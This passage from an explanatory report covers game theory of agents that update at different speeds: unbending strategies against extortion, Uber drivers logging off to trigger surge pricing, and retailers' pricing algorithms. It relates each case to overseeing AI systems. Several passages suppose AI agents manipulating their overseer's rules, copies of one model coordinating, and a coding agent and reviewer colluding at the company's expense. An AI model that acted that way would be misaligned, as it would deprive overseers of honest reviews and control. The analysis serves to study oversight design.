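As the extortioner raises its extortion factor, it earns more against a full cooperator but less against the unbending player. If it adjusts the factor to raise its own payoff against the unbending player, it will therefore end up at 1. Until then, the unbending player earns less than it would by giving in. At a factor of 3, it gets 1.50 per round instead of 1.91.

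Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on who adapts. According to Hilbe and colleagues, extortion in theory succeeds only if the extortioner keeps its strategy fixed or changes it more slowly than the other player. The unbending player succeeds only if the extortioner adapts faster. If neither gives in, the extortioner gets 2.50 instead of 3.73 and the unbending player gets 1.50 instead of 1.91, so both do worse than if one had given in. An overseer has one advantage here, because a system in training is by definition adapting, and a developer can fix the overseer's rule before training starts.

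Follow-up studies tested unbending players against other kinds of opponent. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) paired a fixed unbending player with a learner whose move depends on what the other player did last. The learner came to play a forgiving form of tit-for-tat or to cooperate every time, depending on the type of unbending strategy. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) simulated players who interact only with their neighbours, and found that unbending strategies suppressed extortioners however high the extortion factor was. Both results come from mathematical analysis or simulation rather than experiments with people.

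A code reviewer might apply an unbending rule by approving less of an agent's work whenever its recent quality has dropped, with a cut large enough to leave the agent worse off for the drop. The reviewer would then have to reject some requests that are good enough on their own. The reviewer would also have to notice the drop, and defects can stay hidden, unlike defections in the prisoner's dilemma.

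### Drivers who log off together

Zrnic and colleagues' example of drivers who log off together to trigger higher fares, known as surge pricing, comes from a study by Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson. Sophos News (2017) reports that the researchers interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from the forum UberPeople.net. In one exchange, a driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." The University of Warwick, where two of the researchers worked, says that drivers organised mass switch-offs and also found ways to cancel unwanted fares and avoid shared rides. Of these tactics, only the switch-offs are meant to change what the algorithm does next, since the others exploit its existing rules.

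Interviews and forum posts are good evidence that drivers understood how the algorithm reacts and wanted to use it, but weak evidence that the plan worked. Showing that it worked would require matching the times when drivers logged off with the fares that followed, and comparing them with similar times when nobody had coordinated. Fares also rise at rush hour, when demand is high and slow traffic keeps drivers busy, so drivers who stayed offline until the price rose may have seen an increase that would have happened anyway.

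The column *Your Private Driver* disputes the whole account. It agrees that drivers have long talked about such schemes, but reports no sign that one ever took place and doubts that one would succeed. It offers no data on fares either, so the question stays open. It also points out that the forum's members were a small fraction of Uber's drivers, then over 1.5 million worldwide. This is a serious objection, because each driver does best by staying online while the others log off. Copies of a single AI model would probably coordinate more easily, since they have the same training and tend to behave alike.

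Uber changed its pricing in response to a related problem. *Driver Surge Pricing*, which presents the theory behind the change, proves that the old method of multiplying fares during a surge was not incentive compatible, meaning that drivers could earn more by turning down some trips. The new method adds an amount to the fare instead. This doesn't address mass log-offs, but it is an example of a defence that changes what the rule pays for rather than the algorithm's speed.

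### Sellers who reprice at different speeds

Online retail provides the clearest evidence on players who update at different rates and know it. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) documents that some online retailers can change their prices far more often than others and respond automatically to rivals' prices. For a draft of the paper, Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs from five large retailers. According to the appendix, the data include more than 3.5 million observations for seven allergy brands, including Claritin and Zyrtec, and about 1.55 million of these observations come from a single retailer.

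A shop that reprices every hour is a follower to one that reprices every week. In one model, this difference alone can raise prices above the level that results when all firms set prices at the same time. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by 3 dollars, in a market where the competitive price would be 15 dollars. The rival knows that it can't win customers by cutting its price, because the software will cut the retailer's price too, so it has less reason to keep its own price low.

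As a numerical example, suppose each shop has no costs and sells 45 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 15 and earns 450. The table shows what happens when one shop is slow and the other reacts to it.

| Fast shop's rule | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop earns | Fast shop earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prices set together) | 15.00 | 15.00 | 450 | 450 |
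| Best response to the slow shop | 16.07 | 15.27 | 452 | 466 |
| Always 3 dollars cheaper | 21.00 | 18.00 | 441 | 540 |

In the second row, the slow shop leads and gains a little, but the fast shop gains more by following. Unlike the overseer in the game with x and y, the fast shop responds to an increase with an increase of its own, and it benefits from the slow shop's higher price while charging slightly less. In the last row, the fast shop has committed to a rule and gains a fifth. The slow shop loses slightly, and the rest of the fast shop's gain comes from the customers, who had no say. A company that relies on a reviewer and a coding agent is in the same position as the customers if the two settle into a routine that suits them both.

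The real prices are harder to interpret than the example. No one assigned fast software to retailers at random, so a shop that invests in it probably also differs in size, costs, delivery and customers, and any of these could explain why its prices are higher or lower than its rivals'. Prices may also move together because all the shops face the same allergy season or the same increase from a manufacturer, even if no shop reacts to another. The software that lets a retailer change prices often is usually also the software that tracks its rivals, so the data can't easily separate the effect of speed from the effect of responding by a fixed rule. The simulations by Zrnic and colleagues have the same problem. A cleaner test would vary how often a shop can reprice while keeping its rule the same, as Chasnov and colleagues did with the learning rate in their first experiment.
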